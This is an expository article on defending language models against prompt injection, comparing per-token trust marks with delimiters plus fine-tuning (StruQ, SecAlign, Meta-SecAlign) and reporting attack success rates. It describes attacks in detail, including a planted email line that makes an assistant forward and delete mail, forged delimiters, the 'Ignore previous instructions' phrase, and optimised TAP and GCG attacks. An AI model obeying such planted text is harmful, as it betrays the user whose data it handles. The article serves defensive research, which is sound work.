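# Marking tokens as trusted or untrusted when training language models

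## How trusted and untrusted text reach a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, one small piece at a time, how the text should continue. Companies build such models into email clients, search engines and coding tools, where a single input usually combines instructions from the company that runs the product (the operator), a request from the person using it, and outside material such as a web page or an incoming message. In a prompt injection attack, somebody writes an instruction into the outside material, which the application supplied only for processing, and the model carries it out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022.

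One proposed remedy works on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The application marks every token, outside the text, to show where it came from or how far to trust it, and developers train the model to take instructions only from trusted tokens. The mark can be a single bit or a "colour", a fixed list of numbers for each source that is added to the model's internal representation of the token. Some researchers think that markers at the boundaries of each block of text already do this job when the model is trained properly, and some security specialists doubt that anything a model learns can serve as a security boundary. Much of the dispute depends on how text enters a model.

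### One email, cut into tokens

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the newest message in the inbox. The operator's instructions, which open every conversation, include "Never delete mail without asking the user." The newest message, from a stranger, has two paragraphs about a meeting and then a line telling the assistant to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address and delete this message. The security writer Bruce Schneier described almost the same case in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), and in his account the assistant complied. Greshake, Endres and colleagues had already introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), for attacks in which the attacker has no direct access to the model and only plants text where an application will pick it up. They listed email as one way to deliver that text.

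The application now holds three pieces of text: the operator's instructions from its own configuration, the request from the chat window, and the email from the mail server. A tokeniser, a small program separate from the model, splits each text into words or fragments of words and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), the sentence "You are a helpful chatbot." becomes seven tokens, with "chatbot" split in two and each space attached to the word after it.

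Next the application wraps each text in a chat format, which varies between developers and gives the text a role, meaning a labelled source. The harmony format, which OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A role's place in the ranking is its privilege level. The operator's instructions go into a developer message, the request into a user message, and the email, which a mail-reading tool returned, into a tool message, the lowest-ranked role. Reserved tokens called delimiters separate the messages. Token 200006 opens a message, a short header with the role follows, token 200008 ends the header, and token 200007 closes the message. In a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets a message's role and the model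 never generates it.

What finally goes into the model is one list of integers, with the messages laid end to end.

### The same word, the same vector

The model's first step is a lookup. Its embedding matrix $E$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. That row is the token's embedding. If $t_i$ is the integer at position $i$, processing starts from

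$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{t_i}$$

and each layer then adds something to the running vector at every position:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The function $F_\ell$ includes attention, which lets each position use information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, appends it to the list and repeats the process. The output may be a summary or a call to the tool that deletes mail.

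The word "delete" occurs in both the operator's sentence and the stranger's. If the spelling and the preceding space match, the tokeniser produces the same integer for both, and the lookup returns the same row of the embedding matrix $E$. That row doesn't record who wrote the word. Models also encode each token's position, but this doesn't identify the source, because the fortieth token could come from anybody. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model therefore has to infer from context whether to execute a token or merely process it. The model must learn to do so during training.

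A delimiter does not change these embeddings. It is another token with its own row in $E$, and it affects other tokens only through attention. From the first layer on, "delete" in the email can attend to the opening of the tool message, so a few layers up its vector may differ from that of the operator's "delete" and carry some trace of where the word came from. Training determines whether this trace exists and whether later layers use it. The email's wording can also outweigh the trace, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that it usually does.

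### Typed delimiters and reserved ones

Early advice to developers relied on ordinary punctuation rather than reserved tokens. In spring 2023, a prompt-writing course made in partnership with OpenAI taught them to put untrusted text between triple backticks and tell the model to summarise it. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, showed two ways round this. He first typed backticks into the text himself, so that the block appeared to end early, and added a request for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote. He noted that an application could strip out the backticks, so his second attempt used none. It contained a sentence about owls, a made-up summary of that sentence, and then the panda request, and the model again wrote the poem. He argued that any difference between instructions and input is lost when both become one sequence of integers. These were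 single demonstrations on a 2023 model with only ordinary punctuation to mark the untrusted text, so they now matter more as history than as evidence about current defences.

Reserved tokens can prevent the backtick trick, because a delimiter can have its own integer, different from those produced when someone types the same characters as text. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Yeung, the reserved token that opens a message is the single integer 200264. When the tokeniser handles the same characters as plain text, it splits them into six ordinary tokens (an angle bracket, a vertical bar and so on), none of which is 200264. An application can therefore tokenise the email on its own, as plain text, and add the reserved tokens afterwards, so that nothing the stranger types will produce a reserved token.

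Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that an application's tokeniser may turn delimiters typed in an input string into real ones. Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, guard against the delimiter attack by combining fine-tuning with a filter that removes delimiters from the data before the application assembles the input.

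Imitations can do harm even when the real token is kept out. Yeung reports that many models respond to typed delimiters as if they were real, including invented ones and ones borrowed from another developer's format, though the effect is weaker than that of the actual token. One reason is that the role name in a header is an ordinary word, so "system" is integer 17360 in both a genuine GPT-4o header and a forged one. Yeung's post, published by the security company HiddenLayer, gives examples but no success rates, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. The owl trick needs no delimiter, so no filter of this kind stops it.

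### What the attacker controls

*SoK* (2026), a paper that maps the range of injection attacks, represents the input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user message and $d$ is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memories. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ strictly as content. In the email case, the attacker writes only part of $d$. The attacker can use any words and any format there, but cannot change the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tokeniser or the model's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this capability "resource control".

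An attacker may know about parts of a system that they can't control. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the prompt and the application's formatting but cannot change them. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) goes further and assumes the attacker knows the exact system prompt and all of the model's parameters, but can still attack only through external text. Security researchers normally assume attackers know this much, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks.

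A stranger can write "this message is from the operator" in an email but cannot set the token mark, because the application attaches it outside the text. This protection depends on the application correctly recording where each piece of text came from.

The terminology is not settled. *SoK* and NIST also use the term "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which the hostile instruction is in the user's own message. This overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. In one of their examples of prompt injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to print 10, the top score. Printing 10 is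 not harmful in itself, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against this attack. Token marks, in turn, do not protect against jailbreaks, because the text does come from the user and would be correctly marked as such.

### Where the habit of obeying comes from

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)*, trace prompt injection to two causes: the input does not separate the prompt from the data, and training makes models follow instructions wherever they occur. Marking tokens as trusted or untrusted addresses the first cause. The second arises from training, which developers carry out in stages.

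In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but do little else. Yeung gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, which treats the input "Hello!" as the opening of a document and continues it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on inputs paired with reference answers, in the chat format, until it responds to requests. Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same input, one wanted and one unwanted, and makes the wanted answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent.

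Developers can put planted instructions into the data for any of the later training stages. For the email assistant, a fine-tuning example would contain the stranger's message, including the planted instruction, and a plain summary as the reference answer. A preference pair would also include a reply that follows the instruction, marked as the worse answer.

### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. Papers define success differently. *StruQ* counts an attack as successful if the response obeys the hidden instruction, whether or not the model also performs the original task. The 2025 article by Chen and colleagues uses the injection "Print exactly Hacked!" and counts a success only if the response begins with "Hacked". That test is quick and unambiguous, but it would miss an assistant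 that first writes a proper summary and then deletes the mail. The article also reports the highest rate among several kinds of attack, where another paper might report an average. Because of differences like these, rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

The choice of attacker matters even more. A static attack is a fixed text, often taken from an earlier collection, that testers run unchanged against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises or optimises the text against the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of attack against two defences that rely on the wording and layout of the prompt. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low success rate under static attack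 is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a real attacker can try again with different words.

When the email assistant's application assembles the model's input, it has information about which tokens a stranger wrote, but it passes on a list of integers in which only the boundary tokens and the header convey this. A token mark would convey it at every position, including the second "delete". The question is whether such a mark, together with training to respect it, would reduce prompt injection, and whether the reduction would hold against an attacker who knows about the mark.

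## The case for marking every token

A conventional model's embedding lookup takes only the token $t_i$, whoever wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) defines a second quantity at each position, the provenance value $R_i$, which is either trusted or untrusted. Advocates of token marks would replace the lookup with a function of both, supplied by the application:

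$$h_i^{(0)} = g(t_i, R_i)$$

Their designs differ mainly in the choice of $g$, and in whether later layers can alter the mark.

### Two encoders, or one spare dimension

*Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is one of the most detailed statements of the idea. It attributes these attacks to the same two causes as Chen and colleagues do, training to obey and a single shared context, which also holds the model's own output. When an application asks a model to check a piece of text for a jailbreak attempt, any attempt may already have worked by the time the model begins its answer. Standard secure programming would keep the trusted prompt, the untrusted input, and the output in separate fields, and would give the output partial trust at best.

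Delimiters could separate the three fields. The author accepts that an application can keep forged ones out, but worries about relying on a single token, perhaps very far back, to switch the model permanently and completely from obeying text to only reading it, whatever that text contains. In some designs for very long inputs, a token far from the delimiter may not be able to attend to it at all.

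The first proposal is a new architecture with two encoders and one decoder. An encoder is a stack of layers that turns a whole text into vectors, and a decoder writes the output, using attention to draw on those vectors. One encoder reads the trusted prompt and the other reads the untrusted input. Each decoder layer has several attention units, or heads. Some look only at the prompt, while others, with separate weights, look only at the input. Developers then reward the model for obeying the prompt and penalize it for obeying anything in the input or its own output. In the sample training case, the prompt asks for a translation into French, and the input begins with an order to translate into Russian, followed by a sentence about a fox and a dog. The right answer is a French translation of the whole input, including the order about Russian. The example is well chosen because the real and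 planted instructions have nearly the same wording, so the model can tell which to obey only by their source.

The author hoped that the heads attending to the prompt would learn to follow instructions and the others would learn to pass on content without acting on it, but reported no experiment. A model that ignores instructions in its own output may also reason worse, because step-by-step reasoning involves writing down what to do next and then doing it. The author meant the design for scanning untrusted text, not as a general assistant. A simpler variant uses an ordinary encoder-decoder model, with the prompt in the encoder and the input and output together in the decoder, separated by a reserved token. In *PICO*, Goertzel and Yibelo (2025) proposed a design related to the two-encoder one. It sends system instructions and user input through separate channels that meet only at a controlled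 gate.

The LessWrong author acknowledged in a follow-up that replacing a model's whole architecture is a large change to make for one security problem. According to the post, the network only has to store "one bit, trust vs distrust" about a token's source. A model whose residual stream has $2n$ dimensions could therefore use $2n-1$ of them for the token's embedding and the last for its source, with +1 for prompt, −1 for input and −0.5 for output.

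Every layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers could blur this value. The author suggested two ways to prevent this. Developers could let each layer write to only $2n-1$ of the $2n$ dimensions, leaving the remaining one for the value. Or they could keep all $2n$ dimensions for ordinary use and store the value in an extra, read-only dimension, so that every set of weights that reads the stream takes $2n+1$ inputs. Either way, the value stays the same from the first layer to the last.

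### Colours, role vectors and a second vocabulary

A token can be coloured without reserving a dimension of its embedding. Many models already add a vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, and Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024) points out that the same technique could encode other information, such as the role of the text. Each source would have its own vector, and the application would decide which to add. Researchers have since tested this method as "segment embeddings".

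Programmers on discussion forums have also come up with the idea, apparently on their own, and suggested variations on it. Their comments show that the idea occurs easily to people who learn how models take in text, but they are not evidence that it works.

One of the forum suggestions is to join a one-hot role vector to the embedding. This is a list with one place per role, in which the token's own role gets 1 and all the others get 0. With system, user and tool as the roles, a token from an email would carry (0, 0, 1). Such a vector avoids an awkward feature of the single reserved dimension, where −0.5 puts the model's output closer to hostile input than to the prompt and so builds in a scale of trust. Otherwise it is close to a colour. If $e$ is the embedding, $r$ the role vector and $W$ a weight matrix in the first layer, then

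$$W\begin{pmatrix} e \\ r \end{pmatrix} = W_e\,e + W_r\,r$$

and because $r$ contains a single 1, the product $W_r r$ is just one column of $W_r$. The layer adds a fixed, learned vector for each role, as a colour would, but each matrix has its own set.

A more drastic form of marking gives untrusted text its own vocabulary. The word "delete" gets one integer when the operator writes it and another when it arrives in an email, and each integer has its own row in the embedding matrix. Only the input embedding matrix has to double in size, because the model never has to output a token from the untrusted set.

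A version of this idea appears in *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input*, a US patent by Jonathan Cefalu, Jeremy McHugh and Ron Heichman, granted in April 2026. It claims priority from provisional applications filed in May 2022. According to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), Cefalu reported the vulnerability to OpenAI that month, and the public learned of it only in September.

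In the patent, each token keeps a tag of one or more bits throughout processing. The tag records the token's origin on a scale from unaudited bots and anonymous users up to the company that built the model. Trusted and untrusted text also use "incompatible" token sets with separate dictionaries. Reinforcement learning then penalises the model heavily for acting on any instruction that contains even one token from the user. The rule is this strict because one injected word, such as "NOT" or "JK" (just kidding), can reverse an instruction. Taken literally, it would also stop an email assistant from doing what its own user asks. The patent does allow for a "trusted (user)" tag that only authenticated users may assign.

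The inventors compare their scheme with the Burroughs 5000, a computer introduced in 1961, in which every word of memory had a hidden tag bit marking it as code or data. Programs could not execute a data word. Many later processors have a similar NX (no-execute) bit that covers whole regions of memory. The comparison explains the appeal of marking tokens, but a language model has only its training to enforce the rule that those machines enforced in hardware.

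The patent's first claim also goes beyond marking. The system it describes filters out untrusted instructions before the model executes anything, so the filter has to recognise them. With token marks alone, the whole email reaches the model, including the planted line, and the assistant can mention that line in its summary without acting on it. The patent gives no measurements of how well its design resists attack.

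### One word, marked two ways

Suppose that the embedding of "delete" has only four numbers, (0.4, −0.2, 0.7, 0.1). In the email case, the operator's "delete" and the stranger's both start from this list. Appending a trust bit gives

$$\text{operator: } (0.4,\,-0.2,\,0.7,\,0.1,\,+1) \qquad \text{stranger: } (0.4,\,-0.2,\,0.7,\,0.1,\,-1)$$

A unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If its weight on the fifth number is $w_5$, its totals for the two copies of any word in the vocabulary differ by exactly $2w_5$, ignoring the rescaling that most models apply first. If $w_5$ is zero after training, the mark has no effect on the unit's total.

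For a colour, take (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.2) as the trusted vector and (−0.1, 0.2, 0, −0.2) as the untrusted one. Training would normally choose these numbers. Adding them to the embedding gives

$$\text{operator: } (0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.6,\,0.3) \qquad \text{stranger: } (0.3,\,0,\,0.7,\,-0.1)$$

The list is the same length as before, but information about the source is now spread across its numbers. A unit can recover the source by using the difference between the two colours, (0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0.4), as its weights. Its total is then 0.20 for the operator's "delete" and −0.05 for the stranger's, so a positive total suggests trusted text.

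But the word's own embedding also contributes to that total. Another word, with the embedding (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4), would score 0.16 in the untrusted colour, on the trusted side of zero. A reserved dimension avoids this overlap because word embeddings don't use it. The problem is also much milder in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions rather than four. Training can place the colours in directions that words hardly use, and the LessWrong author expected high-dimensional embeddings to have plenty of unused space.

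Colours are also very cheap, as the following figures for a model of width 4,096 show.

| Form of mark | New parameters |
|---|---|
| One existing dimension reserved for the source | 0 |
| Two colour vectors | 8,192 |
| One extra read-only dimension | about 0.9 million |
| Second vocabulary of 128,256 tokens | about 525 million |

The figure for the read-only dimension assumes 32 layers, each with full-width attention query, key and value matrices and another block four times as wide. At two bytes per parameter, the two colours take up 16 kilobytes and the second vocabulary takes up about a gigabyte. The second vocabulary adds between 6% and 7% to the parameter count of an eight-billion-parameter model.

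A second embedding table gives every word its own untrusted version, whereas a colour is a single vector that shifts all untrusted words by the same amount. It isn't obvious that the extra flexibility helps much. A rare word's untrusted row improves only when that word appears in untrusted training text, while every untrusted token in the training data helps to tune the colour. Zverev and colleagues get a distinct untrusted version of each word without a second table, by rotating the original embedding.

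### Four premises

The case for all these forms depends on the same four premises: the application knows where each token came from; nobody can forge the mark by writing text; the mark is present at the first layer and at every position, however long the input; and training can make the model's obedience depend on the mark. A competent developer can make the first three true and check that they are, but the fourth is an empirical assumption about what a network will learn.

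Kind (2025), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help With Prompt Injection?*, states the first premise explicitly, and recent research assumes it. *Heads of Security* (2026), for instance, assigns every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel normally covers the system prompt, the user's prompt and the model's own output. The untrusted channel covers tool outputs, and a template channel covers tokens such as the one that opens the sequence. Developers can assign tokens differently, for example by marking a passage pasted into the user's prompt as untrusted.

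In the discussion under *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, a LessWrong post about role confusion, one reader suggested that the application could switch on the right internal signal for each token, since it has the token's source. Another asked how the application would identify the right signal. This is simple for the stranger's email, because the text came from the mail server, but harder for text that the model has quoted or summarised.

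Token marks differ most clearly from delimiters on the second premise. Role markers are themselves tokens, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) stresses, so hostile content can imitate them. A token mark has no spelling, so an attacker can't type one, and the application marks anything they do type as untrusted. With a colour, the attacker can still pick words whose embeddings point partly in the trusted direction, as in the example above, but can't change which vector the application adds.

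The third premise holds by construction, and the dispute is over how much it matters. After discussing the proposal with an expert on language models, the LessWrong author conceded that a network can work out a token's source from delimiters alone. For each boundary, a circuit of two neurons can signal whether a token comes before or after it, and training to obey only the prompt would very probably produce such circuits. But the signal would be available only after the second layer, or possibly the third for text between two boundaries, and it would be only as accurate as the learned circuits. A mark supplied at the input has neither limitation, and it does not weaken over a long document because each token has its own mark.

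This argument goes against the "Bitter Lesson", a well-known piece of machine learning advice that general methods with more computation tend to overtake features people design by hand. The author replied that security is a special case. A classifier that is right on 99.99% of inputs would be excellent for most purposes, but an attacker will look for the remaining 0.01%. An attacker who guessed at random, with a 0.01% chance of success each time, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 attempts, and real attackers do better than random guessing. Training also closes this gap slowly, because a model learns only from the cases it gets wrong, and these become scarce as it improves. The author saw no way for training to reach 100% accuracy.

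The same reasoning applies to the fourth premise, as the author said. Marking tokens ensures that every layer has access to the label, but it can't guarantee that the model will never obey an instruction in the input. The network still has to learn how to use the label from a finite number of examples, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it learned badly. At best, a token mark removes the model's uncertainty about where text came from, but the model can still misjudge whether to obey it.

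Experiments are needed to show whether the remaining error is small, and there are reasons to doubt that it will be by default. *LTBD* (2026) notes, in arguing for delimiters with trainable embeddings, that structural separation does not by itself make a model respect the boundary. Ye and colleagues found that wording outweighed correct labels. Those labels were delimiters rather than token marks, but a model that overrides one kind of label might override the other. Someone replying in the discussion of *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection* called role embeddings an interesting line of research and guessed that the hard part would be getting models to use the information.

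Whether a model learns to use the marks may depend on the training examples. If trusted text always reads like instructions and untrusted text always reads like a web page, a model can get every example right from the wording alone, and the weight $w_5$ can stay at zero. A model can't do this in the example with French and Russian, because the two orders differ in little except their source.

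## The case that boundary markers and training are enough

A model may be able to work out which tokens are untrusted without a mark on each one. If nobody outside the application can produce a delimiter, then everything between the delimiters around a stranger's email comes from the stranger. A model that can detect this needs only training examples in which obeying the email is wrong. Systems built on this view change little or nothing in the architecture, so developers can apply them to existing models.

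*LLM keys*, an untested proposal on a discussion forum, proposes surrounding the system prompt with two reserved tokens, keeping those tokens from users, and fine-tuning the model to refuse any input that tries to change the prompt. A commenter replied that, apart from the name "keys", instruction tuning already works this way. The commenter is right about the format, but ordinary instruction tuning doesn't include planted instructions for the model to ignore.

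### Before or after the delimiter

The two-neuron circuit conceded in *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks* is plausible because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose an attention head gives the delimiter that opens the email a score of $s$ and every other token a score of 0. Attention converts scores into weights that add up to 1, so at a position with the delimiter and $n$ other tokens in view, the delimiter's weight is

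$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

The operator's "delete" comes before the delimiter and can't attend to it, so the weight $w$ is 0 at that token. At the stranger's "delete", $w$ is close to 1 if $e^s$ is much larger than $n$. A later unit that turns on when $w$ exceeds one half then labels the token as coming after the boundary.

This circuit can fail in long contexts. With $s = 10$, the weight is 0.96 when the context has 1,000 other tokens but only 0.18 when it has 100,000. Raising $s$ to 15 brings the weight at 100,000 tokens up to 0.97, but training only on short documents does little to push a model toward the larger score. Conversations also alternate between trusted and untrusted blocks. When the user writes again after the email, the email's opening delimiter is still in the context, so the circuit has to find the most recent delimiter.

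The delay that worried the post's author looks minor, since a 32-layer model still has about 29 layers left to use the signal. Imperfect learning is a more serious problem. Someone persuaded by the Bitter Lesson would fix it with more and better training data, but the author doubted that this could ever be enough. An optimised attack is a search for the errors that remain, so it is a much better test of whether such training is enough than a fixed attack.

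### StruQ, from filter to fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built StruQ from two parts, a program that formats the input and a model fine-tuned to read that format. They adapted the layout of Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset, which introduces each part of an example with three hash marks, the word "instruction", "input" or "response", and a colon. StruQ replaces the hash marks, the colon and each of the three words with separate reserved tokens. The trusted prompt follows the instruction marker and the outside text follows the input marker.

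The program deletes anything in the outside text that spells a reserved token. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because an attacker could otherwise hide one copy inside another, and removing the inner copy would leave the outer one complete. It also deletes double hash marks, since typed imitations that used them had some effect on the model.

New tokens have no trained embeddings, so StruQ initializes each one with the embedding of the text it replaces. The instruction marker, for example, starts with the embedding of the word "instruction", and the two diverge during fine-tuning. When the new embeddings started from random values instead, the fine-tuned models were noticeably less useful, because there was too little training to learn the embeddings from scratch.

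The researchers leave half of the Alpaca training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they append the instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the outside text. In the last quarter, they also insert a fake answer to the genuine request, set off with imitation delimiters, before the planted instruction, as in Willison's owl trick. Examples with no outside text can't carry an injection, so they stay unchanged. The reference answer always responds only to the genuine prompt. The planted instructions come from the same dataset as the genuine ones, so their wording doesn't show which to follow, as in the French and Russian example.

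Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and attacked each with 208 test examples, mostly using the injection "Print exactly Hacked!" Two of the attacks adapt to their target. In Tree-of-Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes an injection and revises it over about 100 queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to the injection and uses the target model's gradients to choose better ones. This requires access to the model's weights and about 256,000 queries per example.

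| Attack success rate | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planted instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Usefulness changed little. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older reference model, Llama's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

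The table supports both sides of the argument about imperfect learning. Training on crude injections stopped every handwritten attack almost completely. Even attacks that used near-copies of the delimiters, with a typo or a missing colon, succeeded at most 1% of the time. But an optimised attack still succeeded more than half the time.

Most of the gain came from the training examples. In tests without the filter, planting plain instructions in the data cut the best handwritten attack's success rate from 41% to 16%, and adding the examples with fake answers cut it to 0%. The reserved tokens mattered less. With the filter and the same training, attacks that imitate delimiters succeeded 1% of the time whether the delimiters were reserved tokens or ordinary typed text, though the win rate was 1.6 points lower with ordinary text. Training a model only to reject forged delimiters made it more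 vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 70%.

BIPIA, a defence that other researchers developed at about the same time, also combined delimiters with fine-tuning. Its training data took planted instructions from a different source than genuine ones and included no clean examples. Attacks that began by telling the model to ignore its instructions still succeeded 54% of the time on StruQ's test set, and GCG attacks succeeded every time. The win rate fell from 54% to 26%. Chen and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way might learn to distrust a certain kind of instruction rather than a certain part of the input. The comparison used different base models, so it can't isolate the cause.

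StruQ uses delimiters, but suggests that an architecture with a built-in separation between instructions and data might work better, for example by blocking attention between the two in the first layers.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ's fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer and leaves the wrong one alone. A model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so making one of them likelier does little to suppress any other in particular. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used preference pairs to deal with both. Let $x$ be the email assistant's input, including the planted line, $y_w$ the summary that the user wanted, and $y_l$ a reply that obeys the stranger. StruQ minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. SecAlign instead tracks how far training has moved the log-probability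 of an answer $y$:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The quantity that SecAlign minimises is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the two copies agree, $r$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss is about 0.69. If training leaves the summary's log-probability where it was and lowers that of the obedient reply by 50, the difference in square brackets is 50, $\beta$ scales it to 5, and the loss drops to 0.007. In a test on Llama-7B, StruQ brought the average log-probability of the wrong answers down to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

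SecAlign trains on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers, which need no human labelling. The wanted answer comes from the original example, and the unwanted one comes from the example that supplied the planted instruction, where it is the correct answer. On Llama 3-8B-Instruct, the strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 45% after StruQ training and 8% after SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 89%, 27% and 1%. StruQ lowered Llama's win rate by about 4.5 points, while SecAlign did not lower the win rate of either model.

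These were by far the best results for a trained defence at the time, but the delimiters were probably not responsible for all of them. SecAlign used each model's existing chat format. Llama 3's format separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and a role name, but the format used for Mistral separated them with only a space. Attacks succeeded least often against Mistral, even though it had no unforgeable boundary. The training attacks always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so a model could do well by ignoring whatever instruction came last.

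### The damage at 70 billion parameters

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found just this. The researchers, who have since extended the work to 2026 models, applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it as an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools. In one test, the system message listed some rules and the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. A model whose training attacks always came last in the input returned an empty reply, because it ignored the last instruction, which was the user's request.

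The researchers moved half of the plain planted instructions to the beginning of the data, so that the model could no longer recognize them by their position. They also had the undefended model write its own training answers, using the clean input to produce the wanted answer and the planted instruction alone to produce the unwanted one. SecAlign's answers had come from an older, weaker model, so some of its training had taught the model to copy their style. Outside text gets its own message role, called "input".

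| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tool use), tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP (web browsing), tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo, attacks successful | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent (tool use), attacks successful | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP (harmless extra questions), attacks successful | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
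| GCG, attacks successful | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because a model that rarely completes its task gives an attacker little to hijack. Both changes were necessary, since the model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with just one of them. The rise above the undefended score is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to issue a usable tool call before the training. On Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026, AgentDojo completions fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

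Meta-SecAlign also gives better evidence that a model can learn to treat a whole region of its input as data. When two to ten copies of an injection were blended into the text of news articles, the attack success rate fell from 52.9% to 0.0%, although training had only put injections at the two ends. The defended model also correctly reworded sentences that were themselves commands 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, presumably because the undefended model kept carrying out the commands.

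The results in the GCG row are much less encouraging. The attack still succeeded nearly half the time on the 70-billion-parameter model, more often than on a defended Llama 3.1-8B, where it succeeded 20.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved, and they cite independent adaptive attacks that defeat defences of this kind. They name two successors meant to address this weakness: SecPO, which uses adversarial training, and SecOPD, which they present as an effort to secure models that reason at length before answering.

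### A few trained vectors and a frozen model

If a network can already detect boundaries, it may need very little training to act on them. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze every weight of a model and trained only five new embeddings, about 20,000 numbers, on StruQ's mixture of clean and attacked examples. An application puts the five tokens in front of the whole input when it needs security. If it leaves them out, the original model runs unchanged.

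In Llama 3.1-8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's embedding add up to 34 on average, against 4,332 for a trained defensive token. Starting the training from random values worked better than starting from the embeddings of real text, whereas StruQ reports the opposite for delimiters. Placement also mattered, and the win rate fell from 28.5% to 5.1% when the five tokens were at the end of the input.

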